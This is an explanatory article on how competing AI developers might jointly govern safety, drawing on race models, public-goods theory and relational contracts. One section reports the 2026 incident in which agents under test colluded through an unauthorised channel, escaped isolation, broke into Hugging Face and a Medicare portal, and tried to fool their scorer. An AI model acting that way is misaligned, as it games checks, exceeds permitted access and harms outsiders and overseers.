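# Collaborative governance of AI safety among competing firms

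## What problem do rival AI developers share?

Collaborative governance of AI safety is an attempt by competing developers of advanced AI, public bodies and others affected by the technology to make and apply shared rules about its dangers. The main companies involved are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models that the public can use. Other firms, several of them Chinese, are some months behind, and many of these release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

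The leading firms want the same customers, investors, researchers and computer chips. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Investors can choose among the firms. SpaceX, which has an AI business, sold shares to the public in June, Anthropic filed to do so in October, and OpenAI should follow next year, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). The need for computing power also ties competitors together. Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also resell Anthropic's models, and Google competes with Anthropic as well.

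A company whose product fails usually pays for some of the damage through refunds, lawsuits or lost business. The harm to others that it doesn't pay for is called a negative externality. An AI developer's failure can harm the public, for instance when a model breaks into somebody's computers. It can also harm rivals that had no part in it, by putting customers off AI in general or prompting laws that bind every developer. Even when nothing goes wrong, a firm that moves fast puts pressure on the others to move fast too.

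Economists do not normally treat competitive pressure as a harm to correct, since a baker who sells cheaper bread hurts other bakers but helps customers. Competition becomes a problem if AI developers keep up with rivals by cutting testing or security that outsiders depend on, because those outsiders have no say in the decision. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study when firms would do this.

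### Two break-ins in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's platform, where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions on a computer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and it ran them in closed-off virtual computers with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such exercises looked elsewhere for a way to pass.

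Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been seeking information on how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Their plans depended on a check that OpenAI had never put into its scorer, and the attack did not improve their scores. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine.

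Hugging Face did most of the cleaning up. It detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that by then the company had rebuilt the compromised machines, begun replacing its credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and gone to the police. It advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. A developer's precautions can also create problems for others, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. The providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not tell a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

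The incident also disrupted OpenAI's own work, so the harm was only partly an externality. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to security work, and in late August still had its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. But OpenAI alone had decided how closely to monitor its tests, without input from Hugging Face. It monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

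Information spread slowly both inside and outside OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet. In early July, its security staff responded to an outage the agents had caused and repaired the damaged service, but the leaders of that response did not understand what the messages meant. Testing resumed, and within days the agents had reached the internet again. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the cause, and on 21 July it told Hugging Face and the public. Fuller accounts came out in late July and on 26 August. Between those two accounts, Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to share what it had learned.

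OpenAI took far longer to notify the second victim, Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old agent runs, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and set out day by day in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

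The direct harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the agent reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. Australian taxpayers still paid to close the portal, move the data and staff a taskforce that will consider whether anyone broke the law.

The Australian government's description of the OpenAI breach matters to the company's competitors because it extends beyond OpenAI. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Marles calls the breach a warning about "the technology being developed without safeguards". Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* that experts called for stronger AI regulation. The government was already inclined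 towards an AI safety law in 2027, and Information Age judged that the breach had strengthened the case for it. Such a law, if general, would also bind Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI's competitors bear some responsibility too, though. The Decoder reported that, according to METR, Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR itself had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. If the fault is common to the industry, companies burdened by a law that follows OpenAI's failure may be answering for their own failures. I would not try to estimate how much of the fault is OpenAI's.

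OpenAI faced pressure to move quickly while its largest training run was paused, because it expected other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A competitor that kept training through August would have gained ground without making any of the repairs. By late September, the heads of several AI firms, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, were asking the United Nations to regulate the technology.

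### Why safety knowledge is partly a public good

Every developer that tests agents can use the lessons of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI bore most of the burden of learning them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard economic concept of a public good to this situation. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can stop others from using it. A stable climate has both properties. Ocean fish stocks lack the first, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the next, and academic journals lack the second, because a publisher can require a subscription.

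Knowledge of how agents escape from a test environment is partly a public good. Google can use it without leaving less for OpenAI, but a developer can also keep it secret or share it with only a few others. It becomes a full public good only once someone publishes it.

A firm that does safety research pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Each firm is therefore tempted to free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing any, and Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little safety as a result. They qualify this with a point from the economist Mancur Olson, that an actor with enough at stake may provide a public good alone, whatever the others do. They have powerful states in mind, but a large developer might also fit the description. OpenAI needed secure test environments whether or not anyone else learned from its mistakes, so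 it had much more reason to fix the problem than to publish the details.

The METR investigation shows roughly how much OpenAI was willing to disclose. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They added that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The concern about intellectual property may be real. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also advances capabilities, and the incident offers an example, since OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messaging grew out of training agents to work in teams, a skill its competitors would like to teach their own models.

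### What counts as collaborative governance

The usual academic definition of collaborative governance comes from *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (Ansell and Gash, 2008), which reviewed 137 cases. The paper limits the term to arrangements in which public agencies bring private parties into "a collective decision-making process that is formal, consensus-oriented, and deliberative" to make or carry out public policy, or to manage public programmes or assets. A public body must start the forum. The private members must share in the decisions, so a survey or a focus group does not qualify, although the agency may keep the final say. Members aim for consensus but often fail to reach it.

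Their cases lean towards the United States and towards natural resources, such as the management of rivers and watersheds. Farmers and anglers who share a river will probably still share it in twenty years. It is an open question whether findings from such places apply to a few very large companies in a fast-changing market.

Three other arrangements sit close by, and people often use the names loosely.

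| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | Why a firm would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative governance | Firms, public bodies and other affected parties, jointly | Its own part in the decision, and any legal power the public body holds |
| Industry self-regulation | The firms in an industry, for themselves | Pressure from other members or customers, sometimes with a government behind it |
| Relational agreement | The parties to the agreement | It values future dealings and its reputation; no court enforces the promise |
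| Ordinary regulation | A legislature or public agency, perhaps after consulting firms | Legal penalties |

The rows overlap. For example, a self-regulating industry may depend on relational agreements, and a regulator may adopt rules that an industry wrote. On Ansell and Gash's account, the top row differs from the next two in that a public agency has to take part. They acknowledge that many forms of collaboration involve only private actors, but they leave those out.

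Much of what is called collaboration among AI firms would therefore fail their test. No public agency took part in the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI invited the investigators, defined their task and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected judgement calls in the editing, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. In Australia's taskforce, by contrast, a government is investigating a company that has no share in the decision.

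Hugging Face's users and the Australians who pay for Medicare had no say when OpenAI chose its safeguards. Without a public agency, they would also have no say in a private pact between OpenAI and Google. Such a pact could still reduce the danger to them, but they would depend on the firms' goodwill for that protection.

The computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020) warn in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that collaborative governance is not automatically safer or more effective than institutions governing separately. They define it somewhat differently, as legal governance of AI in which stakeholders exchange reliable information and commitments. They also argue that a committee drawn from several institutions knows more than any one of them and should give more weight to what all its members want, such as human survival, so it is less likely to run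 a reckless risk by accident or on purpose.

Institutions that depend on one another can fail together, and their entangled operations can go wrong in unforeseen ways. If every developer adopted the same monitoring system, for instance, one flaw in it would expose them all. Collaborators may also gain too much power over competitors and the public, which is why competition law exists. Another danger is groupthink, in which members bend their beliefs to fit the group's. Critch and Krueger note that contact with outsiders can correct an institution's errors, but has the opposite effect if the institutions start to see themselves as one large group. They had no theory of when collaboration helps, and suggested looking for lessons in the record of other hazardous work, such as nuclear power and air traffic control.

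## Why might competition lead firms to spend too little on safety?

Suppose two firms are developing the same kind of AI model, and each must choose between testing it carefully and rushing it to market. Each earns 10 if both are careful and 6 if both rush. If only one rushes, it wins most of the customers and earns 18, while the careful firm earns nothing.

Each firm does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Against a careful rival, it earns 18 by rushing and 10 by being careful. Against a rival that rushes, it earns 6 by rushing and nothing by being careful. So both rush and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful does not solve it alone, because a firm that trusts its rival's promise would still earn 8 more by rushing.

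These payoffs cover only the firms. Suppose each firm that rushes also causes 5 units of harm to outsiders, such as the owners of computers that its model breaks into.

| Choices | Earnings of the two firms | Firms' total | Harm to outsiders | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 10 and 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| One rushes | 18 and 0 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Both rush | 6 and 6 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

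Mutual care is best for the firms and for society here. Moving from mutual rushing to mutual care gains the firms 8 between them, but it gains society 18. If it cost 10 to inspect both firms and keep them careful, the inspections would be worth having, but the firms would not pay for them.

With slightly different numbers, the best outcome for the firms is not the best one for society. If demand is so strong that two rushing firms earn 12 each, the firms do best jointly when both rush, earning 24 in total. They then gain nothing from agreeing on safety, even though society gets 14 instead of 20 when both rush.

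Outsiders can also benefit when firms fail to cooperate, for instance in a price war, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Whether the public should want rivals to cooperate depends on what they would cooperate on.

### Models of an AI race

Real firms can be more or less careful, and they may not know how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that allows for both. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners on safety does.

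A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 after any disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

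s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if μ is at least e × n. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams settle at a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster.

Knowledge changes these choices. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it cuts its precautions when the runner-up is close. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to 1. With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

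| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'.

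Nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry, so the table can only suggest the direction of effects. The result about knowledge also assumes that teams choose their safety level once and can't change it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that continuously adjust their speed as they watch each other. In this setup, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival reacts. The setup seems closer to how AI developers behave, since they release models several times a year and respond to one another. The finding therefore gives some reason to prefer openness about progress, despite the 2013 result.

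*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, being first is enormously valuable, but unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe that hurts every firm, whichever one built it. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. As more firms join the race, each puts a larger share into speed.

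If one firm can convince its rivals that it is committed to going slower, they should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In the two-firm example above, the same commitment would be ruinous, because the rival earns more by rushing whatever the careful firm does. The Chicago model differs because firms choose how much to rush, so a rival under less pressure can slow down a little without dropping out of the race.

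The study also finds that once the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News that a firm that drops out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of investment under uncertainty and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

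The effect of resources such as computing power also changes at the same number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because firms spend some of them on safety. A government that restricted chips in such a market might therefore increase the risk. According to the study, AI executives also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to keep up.

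*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for how much rivals would slow down if one firm did. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. In the main scenario, each spends 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule chosen to maximise the firms' joint payoff would cut the share to almost zero and the risk to 6%. If one developer made that cut alone, the others would reduce their share only to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. Acting alone would therefore achieve about a quarter of the common rule's reduction in risk.

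Developers in Gan's model hurry because arriving early improves their odds of winning the market, and because each firm counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, which is a negative externality. Removing the advantage of being early would lower the risk from 75% to 12%, while making each firm count all of the danger would lower it to 33%. Even firms that took full account of the harm they might do would therefore race dangerously if enough business depended on being early.

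Requiring more safety work reduces risk less than one might expect, because developers would respond by going faster, which would offset some of the added safety. If every developer had to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%.

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from a measurement. Gan also assumed the 50% share and set the pull of the prize to match it. With a starting risk of 25% instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the prize accounts for less of the difference. Gan's warning about lone restraint also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what the firms have at stake anyway, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

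### When would a firm choose to be careful?

Some people doubt that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted online in August 2026, starts by noting that a developer can ruin itself by winning. Let W be the gain from winning, D the loss from a disaster and q the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If its rival holds back, a developer should hold back too whenever q is greater than W/(W + D). For someone who thinks a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

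Above that threshold the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other but races if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh reach a compatible result with a different model, where firms always race when the danger is low, may either race or hold back when it is moderate, and don't all race at full speed when it is high.

The essay points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk of SpaceX have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Both are building AI anyway. Perhaps each doubts that the others would stop, as in a stag hunt, or perhaps they value winning more than the essay assumes. It is impossible to tell which from their behaviour alone.

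Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time of writing, list five conditions that make a firm more likely to cooperate on safety. They use "cooperate" to mean taking adequate precautions while still competing on everything else. A firm cooperates if it expects to do better by being careful than by rushing, given how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful.

In the original two-firm example, a firm always earns more by rushing, however much it trusts its rival to be careful. But suppose that customers or regulators punish a firm that rushes alone, so that it earns 8 instead of 18. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, a firm can now expect to earn 10p by being careful and 8p + 6(1 − p) by rushing. Being careful is the better choice when p is above 75%. The table shows how each condition affects this threshold.

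| Condition | What it means | Change to the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm is confident that the other will be careful | None | Above 75% |
| Shared upside | Mutual care pays well | 10 becomes 14 | Above 50% |
| Low exposure | A careful firm loses little if its rival rushes | 0 becomes 4 | Above 50% |
| Low advantage | A firm gains little by rushing alone | 8 becomes 4 | Above 50% |
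| Shared downside | Mutual rushing pays badly | 6 becomes 2 | Above 50% |

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) uses USB connectors as an example of low advantage, where a firm gains little by not cooperating. A manufacturer that departs from the standard makes plugs that won't fit most devices. The paper's example of low exposure, where a firm loses little if its rivals don't cooperate, is the European Union's restriction on lead solder. Electronics makers could switch without worrying about rivals that kept using lead, since those rivals could no longer sell in the EU. A less cautious AI model, by contrast, still works for customers and may even be more useful to them than a safer one.

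Askell and colleagues also argue that cooperation is harder when the leading firms are close together, because a small shortcut can then change who is ahead. But they doubt that being first is always valuable. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many markets late entrants have done better. If that holds for AI, firms have less reason to rush. Firms can also interact repeatedly and respond to each other's past actions, which generally makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter.

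### What AI developers did in 2025 and 2026

The most direct evidence that competition shortens safety work comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate a new model, o3, whereas GPT-4 had undergone six months of tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says the newspaper's sources reported that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who described the tests as less thorough as well as shorter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the approach "reckless", and some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

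People close to the testing complained about its quality and blamed competition, which is roughly what the race models predict. Shorter testing alone would not show that quality fell, since a company can automate tests and reuse old ones. All of this evidence comes from a single newspaper investigation, though other outlets repeated it.

Anthropic may have yielded to similar pressure. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that the company weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 because of competition. The article's publisher, Auton AI News, is a minor outlet, and a weaker policy does not prove that Anthropic skipped any particular test.

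Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, have also criticised how developers handle models before release. In October 2026 they told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Their warning fits the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI had not monitored the reasoning of the agents it was testing. But a careless company with no competitors might have left the same gaps, so these lapses are weaker evidence about competition than the o3 case.

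Developers have sometimes accepted delays. OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns in September 2026 (Otago Daily Times, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, but only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until June, when Anthropic had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks and made them generally available. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes a public post in which Amodei gave this account and estimated that the wait had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

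The simplest version of the two-firm game cannot explain these delays, because in it a firm always rushes. They make more sense if a bad release would hurt the firm itself, or if its leaders care about more than profit. The firms also delayed releases, which customers and journalists can see, while most of the reported lapses involved work inside the companies. This may be because firms are protecting their reputations, but there are too few cases to establish a pattern.

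### Can safety pay?

Outside AI, competing firms often sell safe products. Drug companies can gain a lot by reaching the market early, yet they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers together make it expensive for firms to sell unsafe products. All three could affect AI developers too, though Askell and colleagues expected them to have a weaker effect in AI.

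Buyers reward safety when they can recognise it. Few people would pay much for a car without working brakes, for example. Customers have a much harder time judging whether an AI model will behave safely in unusual circumstances, and even its developer may not know. Many of those at risk are also not customers, like a pedestrian in front of a car with bad brakes, or Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

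Buyers have also had reasons to dislike precautions. Amodei said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. Anthropic has still attracted customers, and its revenue has grown quickly. Revenue figures do not show how many customers chose Anthropic because of its safeguards and how many chose it despite them.

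An insurer could in principle charge careless developers more, but only if it could reliably measure their risk. Askell and colleagues considered such measurement extremely limited in 2019. They also point out that a disaster could cost more than a developer or its insurer could pay. A company worth $100 billion loses at most $100 billion if it causes $1 trillion of damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other $900 billion in damage.

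Courts face the same limit when they order a company to pay damages. They also act after the harm, which may be too late if it is irreversible, and they struggle when many companies each contributed a little. If AI improves very quickly, a firm might gain a decisive lead before customers or courts could respond to how it did so. For ordinary, traceable accidents, though, the prospect of a lawsuit should encourage care.

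Anthropic has long argued, more ambitiously, that a company at the frontier can raise the standard others have to meet by showing that it can build AI responsibly and still succeed. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". He defended the idea in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

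The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices. But the argument also depends on rivals following, and Anthropic's own sacrifices are not evidence that they did. One sacrifice listed was the company's role in SB 53, a California law on AI safety. If rivals are more careful because of SB 53, they are responding to a legal duty, not to Anthropic's example. The Chicago model supports the idea that rivals respond to a believable commitment, but Gan's numbers suggest that the response might be modest.

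Amodei also says that the strategy works only for a company at the frontier, which limits how long that company can wait to release a model. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If Anthropic had held Mythos back until then, the model would have had almost no lead over GLM-5.3 in that skill when it was released.

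## When will rivals keep a promise that no court enforces?

A developer that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't, so several developers might promise one another to slow down together. If no court will enforce the agreement, it will hold only if each developer finds it worth keeping. Economists call this kind of agreement a relational contract.

### How businesses manage without courts

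Ordinary businesses rely on such promises more than their lawyers would like. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) reports on interviews with 68 businesspeople and lawyers, most connected with manufacturers in Wisconsin. Purchasing agents expected to be able to cancel an order by paying only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. One agent explained that "one doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." Only five of 12 purchasing agents had ever been in a contract dispute where both sides had lawyers, and none had gone through a trial.

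Pressures other than the law pushed firms to keep their promises. Sellers wanted repeat orders, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers at trade meetings and country clubs. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for five to 25 years. Some buyers sent report cards to their suppliers' top managers.

Macaulay also noticed that buyers could usually tell whether a seller had kept its promise, because they could test the product against a specification. Broken promises were seldom disastrous, since buyers could take out insurance or split their orders between suppliers. AI developers have neither advantage, because no test settles whether a rival took enough care with a model, and a company can't protect itself from a rival's catastrophe by dealing with somebody else.

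Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, turned the idea into mathematics. In their model a supplier makes something for a buyer, who promises a bonus if the quality is high. Both can see the quality, but neither could prove it to a court. Once the goods are in hand, the buyer could save money by refusing to pay. The supplier would then never trust the buyer's promises again, and the two would deal on worse terms from that point on. If the buyer already owns the goods, it does better to pay as long as

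bonus ≤ (yearly profit with trust − yearly profit without trust) / r,

where r is the interest rate. At an interest rate of 10%, a bonus of $100 is safe if trust is worth at least $10 a year to the buyer. A comfortable alternative weakens the promise. Baker and colleagues show that even a mediocre open market can rule out a better private arrangement, because the parties lose too little by falling back on it.

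The supplier may want to break the agreement too. The agreement still holds if the two firms' combined gain from it is at least as large as their combined temptation to break it, because they can adjust the regular payment between them until neither wants to leave. The economist Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 that the best such agreement can often keep the same terms every period, because the parties can settle accounts in money as they go.

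Most of this work is about buyers and suppliers, who gain from each other's success. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy later described their model as one of "classic buyer-supplier interactions". They also studied alliances between firms in *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (2002), but allies have chosen to work together. Google, by contrast, may well gain customers when OpenAI has a setback. Rivals also can't easily compensate each other with money, since a leading developer that paid a weaker one to hold back would be paying a competitor not to compete. Each developer therefore needs its own reason to keep the promise.

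### Could a written contract help?

In *A New Approach to Contracts*, Frydlinger, Hart and Vitasek (2019) favour a compromise that they call a formal relational contract. It states shared goals and principles, sets up joint committees to deal with surprises, and is legally enforceable, unlike the agreements that Macaulay described. They give the example of FedEx, which handled returns and repairs for the computer maker Dell under a contract of more than 100 pages. FedEx met all its obligations for nearly a decade, but Dell thought it showed no initiative, and FedEx thought Dell's requirements wasted its resources. Neither could afford to leave. The companies wrote a formal relational contract instead, and within two years they had cut costs by 42% and scrap by 67%.

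These results come from three advocates of the method, two of whom had consulted on many of the 57 companies' projects. Nobody had tracked all of the projects' results.

Their account of how agreements decay is still useful for AI. A party that feels badly treated often keeps to the letter of a contract but does the work a little worse, which Hart and the economist John Moore call shading. An engineering firm that is losing money on a project might replace its best team with its cheapest one. Similarly, an AI developer that resented a safety pact could run every test it had promised but assign the work to its least experienced staff.

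Unforeseen events put the most strain on an agreement. In *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, Frydlinger and Hart (2019) ask what guarantees that a relationship will still be worth preserving after a major shock. They think most people are inclined to be fair, and that writing principles such as loyalty and equity into a contract leads each side to give the other's interests more weight. In one of their cases, a Canadian health authority and a group of hospital doctors were still drafting their contract when assisted dying became legal. Nobody knew how much extra work this would bring, so a joint team ran a pilot project to find a fair way to add it to the doctors' schedules and pay. Competing AI developers could set up a similar team, but they would find it harder to develop the same loyalty to each other.

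### How much must the future be worth?

In the earlier example, two firms earn 10 each if both are careful and 6 each if both rush. A firm that rushes alone earns 18, and its rival earns nothing. If they face this choice only once, both rush. Suppose instead that they face it every period, and that each promises to be careful as long as the other is. If either rushes, both rush from then on.

A firm that breaks the promise gains 8 straight away, because it earns 18 instead of 10. In every later period it loses 4, because it earns 6 instead of 10. To compare the two, economists use a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 next period. A loss of 4 in every later period is worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today. The firm keeps its promise if that comes to at least 8, which happens when δ is at least two-thirds. In general,

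δ ≥ (earnings from cheating − earnings from cooperating) / (earnings from cheating − earnings after cooperation collapses).

With these payoffs, the discount factor must be at least (18 − 10)/(18 − 6), or 0.67. If interest were the only reason to discount the future, the promise would hold at any interest rate up to 50% per period. The promise is harder to keep when firms lose less from both rushing. If two rushing firms earned 8 each instead of 6, the minimum discount factor would rise to 0.80.

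Economists know this arithmetic mainly from studying tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without necessarily discussing them. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, reviews what makes such collusion easier or harder. Many of the findings also apply to safety pacts, because their members too have to trust rivals who could profit by cheating, even though a price cartel harms the public and a safety pact should protect it.

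The promise is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to catch. If the rival needs T periods to notice and respond, the cheat earns 18 in each of them, and the requirement becomes δ^T ≥ 0.67. The discount factor must then be at least 0.82 for two periods and 0.90 for four.

The race might also end for good, perhaps because one developer wins it outright. A firm has no later earnings to lose after that, so it should give the future less weight. Baker and colleagues likewise mention that an endless relationship can be read as one in which the parties "die together at a random date". If a firm's discount factor is 0.95 and the race has a 20% chance of ending in each period, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76. At 0.76, the firm still keeps its promise if its rival would respond to a breach after one period, which requires a factor of at least 0.67, but not if the rival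 would need two periods, which requires at least 0.82.

| Periods before the rival responds | Discount factor needed | Chance per period of the race ending that the promise can survive, if δ is otherwise 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | About 30% |
| 2 | 0.82 | About 14% |
| 4 | 0.90 | About 5% |

These figures depend on how long a period is. If 0.76 is a yearly figure and earnings arrive steadily, the promise holds as long as rivals discover cheating within about 17 months. But a rival without access to the cheating firm's records might never find out. Even with its own records, OpenAI took nearly two months in 2026 to understand what its agents were doing.

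The calculation also treats every period as equally important. Ivaldi and colleagues note that cheating is most tempting when the market is at a peak, because the immediate gain is unusually large but the later punishment is no harsher. At a discount factor of 0.76, the future losses from breaking the promise are worth about 12.7 today. That deters a firm in an ordinary period, when cheating gains it 8, but not when the stakes are 60% higher and cheating gains it 12.8. Two developers could keep a promise through several routine releases and break it over the model they expect to matter most.

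### When cheating looks like bad luck

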